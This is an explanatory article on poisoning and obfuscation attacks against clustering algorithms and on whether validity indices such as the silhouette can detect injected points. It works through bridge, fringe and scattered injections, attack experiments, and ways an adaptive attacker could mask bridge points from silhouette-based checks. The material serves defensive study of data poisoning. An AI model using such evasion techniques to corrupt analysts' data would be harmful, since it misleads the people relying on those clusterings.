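# Detecting injected data in clustering: validity indices, overlap measures and centroid distances

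## Clustering without labels and the problem of injected points

Clustering, or cluster analysis, divides data points into groups so that the points within a group resemble one another more than they resemble points elsewhere. Each point is usually a list of numbers, called its features. For a computer program, these might be the number of web requests it sends and the length of the addresses. Clustering doesn't use labels, unlike classification, in which an algorithm learns from examples that people have already labelled. Labels cost money and may not exist for new kinds of data, which is much of the reason analysts use clustering.

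The lack of labels also makes clustering hard to protect. An outsider who can add or alter data points can change the resulting clusters. Each added or altered point is an injected point, and the contamination fraction is the share of all points that are injected. Tampering with a classifier is sometimes easy to test for. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) notes that a defender with clean, labelled validation data can check whether accuracy falls when new training data are added. It treats the "embedded" case, in which the defender cannot identify any part of the data as free of poisoning, as harder. Defenders of clustering are usually in the embedded case and have no labels either.

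### Four clustering methods

In k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k initial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points (the centroid), and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of squared distances between points and their centroids. The final clusters depend on the initial centres, and because squaring gives long distances more weight, a few remote points can move a centroid far.

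Single-linkage hierarchical clustering groups points without using centres. Every point begins as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their two nearest points, one from each. A tree diagram called a dendrogram shows each merger at a height equal to the distance between the merged clusters. To get a set of clusters, the analyst cuts the tree at a chosen height and keeps only the mergers below the cut, so a lower cut gives more, smaller clusters.

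DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) builds clusters from dense regions. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum count, MinPts. A point with at least MinPts neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another share a cluster, and a non-core point within the radius of a core point joins that core point's cluster. DBSCAN treats the remaining points as noise. The analyst doesn't have to fix the number of clusters in advance, and a cluster can take any shape, including a long thin chain.

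A Gaussian mixture model treats the data as draws from several bell-shaped distributions. Each has its own mean, share of the points, and covariance matrix, which describes how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between computing the probability that each point came from each distribution and re-estimating the distributions from the points, weighted by those probabilities. The result is a soft clustering, in which a point halfway between two similar clusters may belong to each with probability one half.

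### Where outsiders can add data

Behavioural malware clustering groups malicious programs by what they do in a monitored environment, so that analysts can study a family instead of thousands of variants. The samples come from public analysis services and from honeypots, machines that deliberately expose known weaknesses. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014) that anyone, including a skilled attacker, could submit samples to services such as VirusTotal and Anubis, where registered users collected their data. In a similar case, described in an AVID vulnerability report (2023), someone used a code-rewriting tool called metame to turn one ransomware file into many mutant variants, which reached VirusTotal. Some of the variants would not run but still counted as members of the same ransomware family. The report concerns the sorting of samples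 into families and mentions no clustering run, so it is better evidence that outsiders can inject samples than that those samples damage clustering.

App markets have been similarly open. Most Android markets at the start of the last decade distributed apps without review, according to Crussell, Gibler and Chen (2011), in *Attack of the Clones*. AnDarwin finds plagiarised Android apps by clustering similar ones, and Crussell, Gibler and Chen, in *AnDarwin*, report running it on 265,359 apps from 17 markets. A plagiarist could therefore have uploaded apps solely to disturb the clustering. Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, worked out how to mount such an attack. They observe that AnDarwin's designers had guarded against people disguising an app, but not against people attacking the analysis itself.

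An attacker can also inject points through network traffic, without an upload page. *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) studies Pleiades, a system that clusters failed domain name look-ups to discover malware that generates long lists of throwaway domains to contact. The infected machines send those look-ups, so whoever controls the malware writes part of the dataset and can add to it by having the machines query other names.

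### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) set out a threat model that later papers have reused. It describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is targeted if the attacker cares about the grouping of particular points, and indiscriminate if any point will do. The attack may harm availability, by making the clustering useless; integrity, by achieving a malicious aim while the system seems to work as usual; or privacy, by revealing information about the people the data describes.

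Two attacks follow from this scheme. In a poisoning attack, which is an indiscriminate attack on availability, the attacker injects points to make the clustering of the genuine points as wrong as possible. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker hides certain points by altering them until they join an existing cluster, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. Biggio and colleagues, for example, altered images of handwritten 3s until they clustered with the 6s. Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008) had earlier described a closely related problem in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*. Records of people with something to conceal tend to be moderately unusual, and they form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones, where many mainstream algorithms miss them.

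The attack in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) does not fit the scheme neatly. It alters a single existing point near the boundary between two clusters to make other points switch clusters. These other points, called spill-over points, are genuine and unaltered.

In the 2013 model, an attacker's knowledge covers the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. Biggio and colleagues analyse an attacker with perfect knowledge, who has all of these, because that case gives the worst possible damage. A more realistic attacker collects substitute data from the same source, for instance with her own honeypots. Chen and colleagues grade their attackers by how much of the defender's data they hold. The minimal attacker sees only her own infected machines and public sources, the moderate one has a comparable dataset from a source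 such as a university network, and the perfect one has the defender's own data. Even the minimal attacker evaded clustering at a rate of 75%. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) assumes no prior knowledge of the algorithm or its parameters.

The 2013 list leaves out the defender's check, which is a serious omission for the measurements discussed here because an adaptive attacker knows which check is in use and chooses injected points that pass it. Miller and colleagues think it plausible that an attacker knows everything about a classifier, but less plausible that she also knows everything about a detector running beside it. Their review also reports that attacks built with knowledge of a defence have defeated quite a few defences, so it seems safer to assume that the attacker will learn the check.

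An attacker's capability is defined mostly by how many points they can inject. Clustering has no separate test stage, so an attacker can influence the outcome only through the data. *Sonic* (2024), an attack that searches for good injections with a genetic algorithm, assumes the attacker controls a small percentage of the dataset. It also limits the size of each change and tries to alter few features, so that a person looking through the data won't notice anything. Applications add further constraints. Malware has to keep working, so the 2014 study by Biggio and colleagues lets the attacker add behaviours to a sample but never remove any.

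### A distance between two clusterings

To state how much damage an attack does, one needs a number for the difference between two clusterings of the same points. Comparing the cluster numbers directly would not work, because cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in the next. Biggio and colleagues compare pairs of points instead. Let Y be the assignment matrix of the first clustering, with a row for each point, a column for each cluster, and a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster (0 elsewhere). Let Z be the same for the second clustering, and let a prime stand for the transpose. The product YY′ then has a row and a column for every point, and it holds a 1 wherever two points share a cluster. The distance is

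d(Y, Z) = ‖YY′ − ZZ′‖,

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm: square every entry of the matrix, add the squares up, and take the square root.

Suppose four genuine points lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6, and single linkage clusters them with the cut at height 2.5. The gap between 1 and 5 is 4, so there are two clusters, {0, 1} and {5, 6}. An attacker then adds a point at 3. It is 2 away from both 1 and 5, which is below the cut, so all the points merge into one cluster. An injected point that joins two clusters is called a bridge point. The score for the attack compares the two clusterings on the four genuine points only. Before the attack, the rows of YY′ are 1100, 1100, 0011 and 0011. After it, every entry of ZZ′ is 1. The matrices differ in eight entries, so the distance between them is √8, or about 2.83. If only the point at 5 had moved to the cluster containing 0 and 1, three pairs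 would have changed, which is six entries, and the distance would be √6, or about 2.45.

Each changed pair appears twice in the matrix, so the distance equals the square root of twice the number of changed pairs. Biggio and his co-authors describe it in both papers as a count of pairs, which is not quite right. In the 2014 paper, they report a distance of 250 on 329 malware samples and interpret it as 250 changed pairs. If they plotted the norm as they define it, 31,250 of the 53,956 possible pairs changed, or about 58%.

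For a poisoning attack, the score includes only the genuine points, because the injected ones would bias it. For an obfuscation attack, Biggio and colleagues apply the same formula to all points, including the hidden ones, to measure how far the resulting clustering is from the one the attacker wanted. This distance is zero when the attack is perfect, because the hidden points have joined their new cluster and any two genuine points that shared a cluster, or didn't, are still that way.

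### Why the defender cannot compute the distance

The formula requires Y, the clustering of the data before the injection. An attacker with perfect knowledge has Y, and so does a researcher who stages an attack. The defender has only the contaminated data and their clustering. She also does not know which rows to leave out, and would delete the injected points if she did.

In the example of four points on a line, the measured damage depends on where the dendrogram is cut. If the contaminated dendrogram is cut at 1.5 instead of 2.5, the point at 3 becomes its own cluster, the genuine points group as before, and the distance to the clean clustering is zero. Biggio and colleagues gave the algorithm this advantage in their experiments by using the cut that came closest to the clean clustering after each injection. They concede that this may be unrealistic, since the algorithm does not know the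 clean clustering, but they chose it because it gives the least damage the attack would do. A real defender has to choose the cut by some other rule, and cannot tell from the values 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6 alone whether 3 was injected or is genuine evidence that the two groups were always one.

Chhabra and colleagues face the same difficulty from the attacker's side. Without labels, "misclustering" has no settled meaning, so they define it by the change from the earlier clustering and reuse the distance above. Other work studies how stable clusterings are under perturbation, but Biggio and colleagues warn against relying on it directly, because an adversary generally targets her noise at the algorithm rather than adding it at random.

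### Raising an alarm, naming points, bounding damage

A defender without access to the distance can still try to flag a suspicious dataset by computing one number from the data or the clustering and comparing it with a threshold. This gives a single verdict on the whole dataset, which may be a false alarm or a miss. Even after a correct alarm, she must discard the whole batch or check it by hand.

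Identifying the injected points requires a score for every point, and both missed injections and false alarms do harm. Genuine points that look odd are often the valuable ones, such as the first samples of a new malware family. Crussell and Kegelmeyer attempted this task against their own attack, using outlier detection to find and remove the added apps. Spill-over points make the task harder because they are genuine points whose cluster has visibly changed. A check that flags them mislabels genuine data and misses the altered point, which Chhabra and colleagues take care to keep from looking like an outlier. An alarm can also detect every poisoned dataset yet rank the points within each one no better than chance, so detecting poisoned datasets is no evidence that a method can identify the injected points.

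An analyst can limit the damage without finding the injected points by using a clustering method whose result provably cannot change by more than a stated amount as long as the contamination fraction stays below a stated limit. This guarantee also holds against an adaptive attacker if the genuine data meet its assumptions, but it does not show whether an attack occurred. Miller and colleagues make much the same distinction for classifiers, between anomaly detection and robust classification.

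Little research addresses these problems. Crussell and Kegelmeyer knew of no clustering algorithm designed with an adversary in mind. Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed 86 papers and found poisoning attacks against most types of unsupervised learning but a noticeable lack of defences, apart from a privacy technique. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), however, lists rejecting samples with anomalous clustering behaviour as one defence. According to *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), most poisoning studies of self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data, measure performance on a later classification or detection task and so reveal little about how poisoned samples reshape clusters.

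Most of the candidate measurements therefore come from ordinary statistics, whose practitioners were concerned with noise rather than deliberate attacks. A cluster validity index gives a whole clustering a single score from the data alone, usually by comparing how compact the clusters are with how far apart they are. Misclassification overlap is the probability that a point drawn from one cluster's fitted distribution would be assigned to another cluster. Centroid distance scores each point by how far it lies from the centre of its cluster. It can be measured in the data's units or, as the Mahalanobis distance, in units of the cluster's spread in each direction.

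## How injected points change a clustering

In the earlier example, single linkage with the cut at 2.5 divides the four genuine points at 0, 1, 5 and 6 into {0, 1} and {5, 6}. Depending on where the attacker puts it, an injected point can change the number of clusters, their spread, the separation between them, or the local density (how many points lie near a given position).

### The trace of each kind of injection

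A scattered point lands at random, usually far from everything else. If it lands at 20, single linkage makes it a cluster of its own. The number of clusters rises to three, and the genuine clusters keep their spread and separation. The same point does much more harm to k-means with k fixed at 2. Suppose k-means starts with 20 in the same cluster as 5 and 6. That cluster's centroid is then 10.3, so 5 is closer to the other centroid and moves to that cluster. After the centroids update, 6 moves too. K-means ends with all four genuine points in one wide cluster and the injected point alone in the other.

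The bridge point at 3, which merged the two clusters in the earlier example, lowers their separation and raises the density in a region that was empty. Biggio and colleagues credit both bridging and fringe placement to Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

A fringe point sits just outside the border of an existing cluster. A point at 7.5 is close enough to 6 to join that cluster, which widens it from 1 to 2.5 and moves its centroid from 5.5 to about 6.2. The number of clusters and the gap between them don't change. A fringe point on the inner side, at 4, would also narrow the gap from 4 to 3. The attacker can keep these changes small by placing the point close to the border.

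An attacker can also add a whole inauthentic cluster, for instance three points at 12, 12.2 and 12.4. The number of clusters rises by one, and the genuine clusters don't change. The clustering looks better on average, because mean cluster width falls from 1 to 0.8 and the mean gap to the nearest other cluster rises from 4 to about 4.7.

| Injection | Number of clusters | Spread | Separation | Local density |
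|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered points | Single linkage: up by one per isolated point. K-means: fixed by the user | Single linkage: no change in genuine clusters. K-means: can grow sharply | Single linkage: no change between genuine clusters | Very low around each injected point |
| Bridge points | Falls if the cut is fixed, can rise if the algorithm may move the cut | Large in the merged cluster | Falls | Rises in the gap |
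| Fringe points | No change | Grows slightly | No change, or falls slightly | Rises at the cluster's edge |
| Inauthentic cluster | Up by one | No change in genuine clusters | No change between genuine clusters, and the average can rise | High in a region that was empty |

The attack experiments described below test scattered points, bridges and altered points. None injects a whole cluster, so the last row is based only on geometry.

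### Bridges against single linkage

Biggio and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments in 2013. They attacked single linkage on three datasets, adding one point at a time and repeating each experiment five times. Two of their five strategies used random positions. The other three placed points as bridges between clusters and differed in how they chose which bridge to use. The attacker had perfect knowledge, and the algorithm could move the dendrogram cut after each addition to limit the damage.

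The first dataset was artificial, with 80 two-dimensional points in banana-shaped groups. Single linkage initially divided the points into four clusters. After the attacker added 20 points, a contamination fraction of 20%, there were about 7 to 14 clusters, depending on the attacker's strategy.

Although bridges join clusters, they can increase the number of clusters because the cut can move. Suppose the genuine points 0, 1, 5 and 7 form two clusters, {0, 1} and {5, 7}, and the attacker adds 3. Any cut high enough to keep 5 and 7 together now joins everything, including four pairs of genuine points that were previously separate. A lower cut separates 5 from 7 but changes no other pair of genuine points. An algorithm that minimises the number of changed pairs therefore takes the lower cut and returns four clusters, {0, 1}, {3}, {5} and {7}.

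Two scores describe this pattern. The split score counts the final clusters that contain points from a given initial cluster. The merge score counts the initial clusters whose points appear in a given final cluster. Both equal 1 when the attack changes nothing. In the small example, the initial cluster {5, 7} has a split score of 2, and every final cluster has a merge score of 1.

The paper defines each score as the maximum over all clusters, but the figures it reports must be averages over clusters. The merge score for the digit images is 1.02, which cannot be the average of five maximums because each maximum is a whole number. Averaging over clusters does give 1.02, since three clusters of digit images split into 34 pieces each make 102 pieces, spread over 100 final clusters.

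On the banana data, the most damaging strategy split each initial cluster into 3.85 pieces on average (the split score), and each final cluster contained points from 1.22 initial clusters on average (the merge score). Random points also did some harm, with a split score of 1.15 and a merge score of 1.29. In two dimensions, a random point inside the range of the data has a fair chance of landing between two groups.

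The malware experiment used 475 samples per run, drawn from an existing set of 1,000 collected in March 2010. Six numbers, including the request count and average URL length, described each sample's web traffic. Biggio and colleagues chose the initial cut with the Davies–Bouldin cluster validity index and got about nine clusters. After 25 injected points (5%), the better bridging strategies had produced 20 to 25 clusters, with split scores of 2.41 and 2.76. A later passage mentions three initial clusters, which looks like a mistake because three clusters split into 2.76 pieces each would make only about eight.

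The third dataset contained 330 images each of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, with 784 pixels per image. Only images close to the average for their digit were kept, so the three initial clusters were unusually tidy. Bridging increased the number of clusters to 100, the most that the experiment allowed, at a contamination fraction of just 0.2%, or about two images. These clusters were still nearly pure, with little mixing of digits. The first injected images looked like blends of the two digits they were meant to connect.

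Random points did not change the grouping of the genuine points in either the malware or the digits data, because each one lay so far from the rest that single linkage gave it a cluster of its own. Choosing the best of several random positions made the attack slightly more effective on the malware but not on the digits. Biggio and colleagues attribute the result on the digits to the high dimension of the image data, where a few random draws almost never land in a useful position. They also warn against treating high dimension as a protection, since two well-placed images were enough to disrupt the clustering of the same data.

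The number of clusters is therefore a poor way for a defender to detect harmful injections. If each point formed a new cluster, 25 random points would take the malware data from nine clusters to about 34. That is more than the harmful bridges produced, even though the random points did no damage.

### Hiding altered points in an existing cluster

In the obfuscation experiment, Biggio and colleagues added 100 images of the digit 3 to the 990 others, which gave four clean clusters. They then moved each 3 in a straight line towards the nearest 6, up to a maximum distance, and raised that maximum step by step.

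The attack worked best when the alterations were moderate in size. Small changes broke the cluster of 3s into two or three pieces. At a maximum distance of about 3 to 4, all the 3s joined the 6s and the attacker's error fell almost to zero. Beyond 4, some of the 3s separated again and the number of clusters went back to four. At the middle distances, some altered images lay between the two digits and linked the other 3s to the 6s. At larger distances, those images moved in among the 6s and no longer linked the remaining 3s to them.

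The successful images still looked much like 3s to a person. Biggio and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that an attacker could alter only a few images and use them to connect the others, which would stay unchanged. Most of the hidden points would then show no signs of tampering, so a check that examines points one by one would find very little.

### A fixed cut, and a different linkage

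The following year, Biggio and colleagues studied Malheur, an open-source tool for behavioural malware clustering. Its features record which of about 80 kinds of action a program performed. The attacker could only add actions to an existing sample, and so could not always place a bridge exactly midway between two clusters.

They split 3,131 samples in half. On one half, whose malware families they knew, they found the cutoff distance that best reproduced the families, and they kept that cutoff while attacking the other half. With 2% contamination, the number of clusters fell from 40 to 5. That took about 31 injected programs, roughly one for each cluster lost. With 5% contamination, all the samples ended up in a single cluster.

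The number of clusters fell here, whereas the same kind of injection made it rise in 2013. The results differ because an algorithm that cannot lower the cut cannot separate clusters once a bridge has joined them. Anyone who uses the number of clusters to detect bridging therefore needs to know how the analyst sets the cut to tell whether a rise or a fall is suspicious.

The attack did less damage to a second collection, which had 657 samples from five malware families prominent in 2013. It merged some clusters and then stalled, because the remaining bridges were too far from the clusters on either side and became clusters themselves. Biggio and colleagues think this may be because the second collection had fewer features, which gave the attacker fewer ways to adjust a sample. That explanation is weak, since the second collection had 78 features and the first had only 85. Randomly injected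 samples again ended up in clusters of their own and did not change the existing ones.

Single linkage is an easy target because it measures the distance between two clusters by their closest points. Complete linkage uses the two farthest points, and one point in the gap does not bring those any closer. *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering* (2014) still reports an effective attack, designed for that method, on artificial data, malware and digits. Crussell and Kegelmeyer then showed that bridges can also merge DBSCAN's clusters.

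### Attacks that need not know the algorithm

Each of these attacks was built for one clustering algorithm. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, by Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, describes an attack that isn't tied to a particular algorithm. The attacker submits altered data to the clustering algorithm, sees the resulting clusters and keeps the alterations that work best, using a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly combines and randomly changes its better candidates). The attack changes existing points rather than adding new ones. It limits the size of each change and penalizes changing many features.

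The damage was measured by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 when two clusterings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. On 1,600 pictures of boots and shirts, AMI fell as the alterations grew for all three algorithms tested: k-means++, a version of k-means with better starting centres; Ward's linkage, which merges the clusters whose union adds least to the spread; and spectral clustering, which groups points using a network of similarities. Spectral clustering did worse than k-means++, and the gap was wider on a second image collection, for which a neural network had computed the features. These better features improved the clustering of unaltered data but did not make it robust to alterations.

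In one test on newsgroup articles, they ran k-means 20 times from different starts and kept the clustering with the highest silhouette score, a validity index that compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. They did much the same for spectral clustering with three similarity measures. The attack still reduced AMI substantially for both methods, so picking the clustering that scores best on the altered data evidently doesn't recover the original one.

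Alterations that Cinà and colleagues computed on one sample of boot and shirt images also damaged the clustering of another sample that the attacker had never seen. Images altered to mislead k-means++ also lowered the accuracy of several trained classifiers. When the attacker could change only one image, Cinà and colleagues' method misplaced 12 images of the digits 4 and 1 on average while altering 75 pixels, compared with 11 images and 152 pixels for the earlier spill-over attack by Chhabra and colleagues.

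### Speed, and transfer between algorithms

The black-box search is slow because it clusters the full dataset again for every candidate. *Sonic* avoids most of this work by clustering the untouched data once and then updating the result for only the altered points. Its incremental clustering method approximates HDBSCAN, a successor to DBSCAN that adapts its radius to the density of each region.

The version published in January 2026 reports that *Sonic* ran 27 times faster than the earlier attack on 4,000 digit images when the attacker controlled 1% of them, and 84 times faster on a larger image collection. The two attacks did about the same damage to HDBSCAN's clustering. Before any tampering, HDBSCAN's clusters matched the true digit labels with an AMI of 0.959, so the attack did not depend on a poor initial clustering. The speedup lets researchers test clustering methods on datasets that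 were previously impractically large, and attackers can use it too.

The 2024 preprint also tested transfer, meaning whether alterations computed against one algorithm also damage another's clustering. The table gives the AMI between the clusterings before and after the attack, so lower numbers mean more damage. *Sonic* computed all the alterations against its approximation of HDBSCAN. The percentages are the share of points altered, and the second figure is the largest change to any feature.

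| Algorithm attacked | Digits, 1%, 0.2 | Digits, 10%, 0.5 | Newsgroups, 5%, 0.2 | Newsgroups, 10%, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ward's linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Altering 1% of the digit images nearly destroyed HDBSCAN's clustering but did not affect the clusterings from complete and Ward's linkage. Those two got worse once the attacker could alter 10% of the images by larger amounts. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that methods based on averages or on density would resist poisoning better than single linkage. The HDBSCAN results are evidence against that assumption for density-based methods.

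The very low scores for DBSCAN and single linkage in the last two rows need cautious interpretation, because they are the same for a weak attacker and a strong one. The weak attack may already have done all the damage it could, or these clusterings may have been so fragile, with the settings used, that almost any disturbance would have changed them. A run with random alterations of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but the preprint doesn't report one.

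Transfer also depends on which algorithm the attacker imitates. On the newsgroup articles, HDBSCAN kept an AMI of 0.96 when *Sonic* computed the alterations against DBSCAN or single linkage instead, even with the larger budget. This may help a defender, but only if the attacker imitates the wrong algorithm.

### How much alteration a clustering tolerates

The experiments so far measure damage after an attack. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, ask instead how far the data can move before the clusters change at all. They study convex clustering, which gives every point xᵢ a centre yᵢ of its own and chooses the centres that minimise

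½ Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖.

The first sum keeps each centre near its point. The second pulls each pair of centres together with strength γ, weighted by wᵢⱼ. Points whose centres coincide form a cluster. The problem always has exactly one solution, so unlike in k-means, the result doesn't depend on a starting position.

Zheng and Li build on an earlier theorem that gives a range of γ within which convex clustering recovers a given set of clusters. The largest distance between two points in the same cluster sets the lower end of the range, and the distance between the two closest centroids sets the upper end. For the points 0, 1, 5 and 6 with all weights equal to 1, the range is 0.5 to 1.25.

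Suppose the analyst uses γ = 1.1 and an attacker moves the point at 5 towards the other cluster. The centres shift with every small movement, but the clusters stay the same until the point reaches 3.8. Just below 3.8, the range no longer contains 1.1, and the moved point joins those at 0 and 1.

In Zheng and Li's experiments, convex clustering likewise withstood moderate perturbations, and with larger ones the number of points that changed cluster rose in steps. A defender can't use the condition directly as a test, since checking it requires the clean clustering. The condition also covers only changes to existing points. An added point adds new weights to the sums, so the analyst would have to work out the range again.

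Their bilevel models nest one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker picks the perturbation that changes the clusters most, given that the clustering algorithm will then find its own best solution. To do this, the attacker needs a measure of change to maximise. In their tests, a function based on the Rand index, which counts pairs of points that two clusterings treat alike, worked well, but normalised mutual information, a close relative of AMI, did not.

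## Cluster validity indices as a test for injected points

A defender can't compute the distance to the clean clustering, but she can compute a cluster validity index, which requires only the data and the cluster assignments. Analysts usually compute an index for several clusterings of the same data and keep the clustering with the best score. To test for injected points, a defender would instead keep the clustering method fixed and measure how the score changes when the data change.

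### Five indices

The silhouette width shows how much closer a point is to its own cluster than to the next one. Manukyan and Ceyhan (2019), in *Parameter Free Clustering with Cluster Catch Digraphs*, give the standard formula. Let a(i) be the mean distance from point i to the other points in its cluster, and b(i) the mean distance from point i to the points of the nearest other cluster. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}.

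The value ranges from −1 to 1. It is near 1 for a point deep inside a well-separated cluster, 0 for a point equally close to two clusters, and negative for a point closer to another cluster than to its own. A point alone in its cluster has no a(i), so it scores 0 by convention. The mean over all points is the score of the whole clustering.

The silhouette's a(i) and b(i) are average distances between pairs of points, so some papers are wrong to describe the index as centroid-based. Baragilly and Gabr (2025), in *High-Dimensional BWDM*, group it with two indices that do use centroids and blame the centroids for its sensitivity to outliers. The silhouette is sensitive to outliers, but this is because one remote point can raise an average distance. The confusion may come from a common shortcut. Semoglou, Likas and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Silhouette-Driven Instance-Weighted k-means*, replace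 a(i) and b(i) with the point's distances to its own centroid and the nearest other centroid, which are much faster to compute. They call this a proxy and give the pairwise version as the standard one.

The Davies–Bouldin index does use centroids. Let Sₖ be the mean distance from the points of cluster k to their centroid, and Mₖₗ the distance between the centroids of clusters k and l. With K clusters,

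DB = (1/K) Σₖ maxₗ≠ₖ (Sₖ + Sₗ) / Mₖₗ.

Each cluster contributes its worst pairing, where the combined spread is largest relative to the gap. Lower values are better.

*Recovering the number of clusters in data sets with noise features* (2016) gives the formula for the Calinski–Harabasz index, which works with squared distances. Let T be the sum of squared distances from all N points to the overall mean, and W the sum of squared distances from the points to their own centroids. Then

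CH = ((T − W) / (K − 1)) / (W / (N − K)).

It is high when the clusters are tight and their centroids lie far apart.

Dunn's index is the smallest distance between two clusters divided by the largest cluster diameter, and a higher value is better. In the example below, the distance between two clusters is the distance between their nearest points, and a cluster's diameter is the distance between its two farthest points.

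All four suit compact, roughly round clusters. Density-based clustering validation (DBCV) is an index for clusters of any shape. Hahsler and Piekenbrock, in *Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise (DBSCAN) and Related Algorithms*, describe how their software computes it. It first lengthens the distances around points in sparse surroundings. It then joins the points of each cluster into a tree, using the shortest links that connect them all. Points with more than one link are internal points. The sparseness of a cluster is the longest link between its internal points, and the separation of two clusters is the shortest lengthened distance between an internal point of one and an internal point of the other. A cluster C whose separation from its nearest neighbour is sep(C) then scores

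V(C) = (sep(C) − sparseness(C)) / max{sep(C), sparseness(C)},

and DBCV is the average of these scores, weighted by each cluster's share of all the points. Noise points count in the total but belong to no cluster, so a clustering with more noise gets a lower score.

### A falling score

Suppose the genuine points are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, in two clusters. The point at 0 is on average 1.5 from the rest of its cluster and 11 from the other cluster, so its silhouette is (11 − 1.5)/11, or 0.864. The points at 1 and 2 score 0.900 and 0.833. The other cluster is a mirror image, and the mean silhouette is 0.866. A defender who has recorded this value could raise an alarm if a later batch scores clearly lower. (DBCV is missing from the table because each clean cluster has only one internal point, which is too few for a meaningful value.)

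| Data | Clusters | Mean silhouette (higher is better) | Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | Calinski–Harabasz (higher is better) | Dunn (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 150 | 4 |
| Bridge point at 5 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.241 | 43 | 1 |
| Three points at 1 | 2 | 0.911 | 0.100 | 350 | 4 |
| Three points at 100, genuine groups merged | 2 | 0.954 | 0.053 | 803 | 7.3 |
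| Three points at 100, genuine groups separate | 3 | 0.910 | 0.091 | 13,367 | 4 |
| One point at 100, genuine groups separate | 3 | 0.742 | 0.091 | 3,862 | 4 |

The bridge point at 5 joins the left-hand cluster, and all four indices get worse. Dunn's index changes a lot because it depends on the nearest pair of points in different clusters and the width of the widest cluster, and the bridge changes both. DBCV would respond less because only one link connects 5 to the rest of its cluster's tree. This means 5 is not an internal point, so the long gap between 2 and 5 doesn't count towards the cluster's sparseness.

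Three injected points at 1 have the opposite effect. They make the left-hand cluster denser, the mean silhouette rises to 0.911, and no index gets worse. If the attacker's goal was to hide three records in that cluster, the obfuscation attack succeeds and scores better than the clean data. The case also confirms that the silhouette doesn't depend on centroids, because the silhouette of the genuine point at 0 rises from 0.864 to 0.891 while the centroid stays at exactly 1. The centroid shortcut would leave that point's score unchanged. The shortcut also gives a mean of 0.933 for the clean data, so a defender has to use the same version before and after the injection.

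An adaptive attacker can use such points to hide a bridge. With the bridge at 5 and four more points at each of 1 and 11, the mean silhouette is 0.878, above the clean value. Eight extra points is a lot when only six are genuine, but in a large dataset the attacker may not need them. In experiments by Biggio and colleagues, two injected images among 990 were enough to break up the digit clusters. If the other silhouettes stayed the same, two points could lower the mean of that many by at most about 0.004. The mean can change noticeably only if the bridges also change how the genuine points are grouped.

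If the bridges merge all the clusters into one, as in the 2014 malware experiment of Biggio and colleagues, none of the indices above is defined, because there is no other cluster to compare it with. A defender would notice that only one cluster was left without computing an index.

### Low silhouettes of single points

The silhouette also scores each point individually, so a defender can look for the lowest scores. In the example, the bridge is easy to find. The point at 5 is on average 4 from its own cluster and 6 from the other, so its silhouette is 0.33, while the next lowest is 0.76. The test still works under the cover described above, which restores the mean to 0.878 but leaves the score of the point at 5 unchanged.

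The silhouette score is worse at detecting injected points that lie outside the clusters than those that lie between them. Suppose the attacker adds a point at 20 and the analyst keeps two clusters. The injected point joins 10, 11 and 12 and scores 0.526. The genuine point at 10 has the lowest score in the data, 0.519, because the injected point has raised its average distance to its own cluster.

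An attacker can also defeat the test by injecting several bridge points at the same place. With three points at 5, the mean silhouette is higher for three clusters (0.808) than for two (0.713), so an analyst who uses it to choose the number of clusters would treat the injected points as a separate cluster. Each injected point then has a silhouette of 1, the maximum, because the distances within its cluster are zero. The genuine point at 2 now has the lowest silhouette, 0.5, because the injected cluster is close to it. Removing the lowest-scoring points would therefore delete genuine data and keep all the injected points.

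Spill-over points should cause a similar problem. In the attack by Chhabra and colleagues, the genuine points that switch clusters are likely to lie near the boundary, where silhouettes are low. The altered point isn't an outlier, but it can also have a low silhouette, because it can lie between two clusters without being far from either. The test might therefore catch the altered point, but it would probably also flag unaltered points nearby.

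Many datasets contain plenty of points with low silhouettes before any attack. Semoglou and colleagues ran ordinary k-means on a collection of spam and non-spam text messages and got a mean silhouette of only 0.099, so a low-scoring point in data like that is unremarkable.

### Steering the number of clusters

Manukyan and Ceyhan describe the usual way to choose the number of clusters for k-means, which is to run the algorithm with several values of k and keep the result with the highest mean silhouette. This works on the clean example, where two clusters score 0.866 and the best division into three scores about 0.51.

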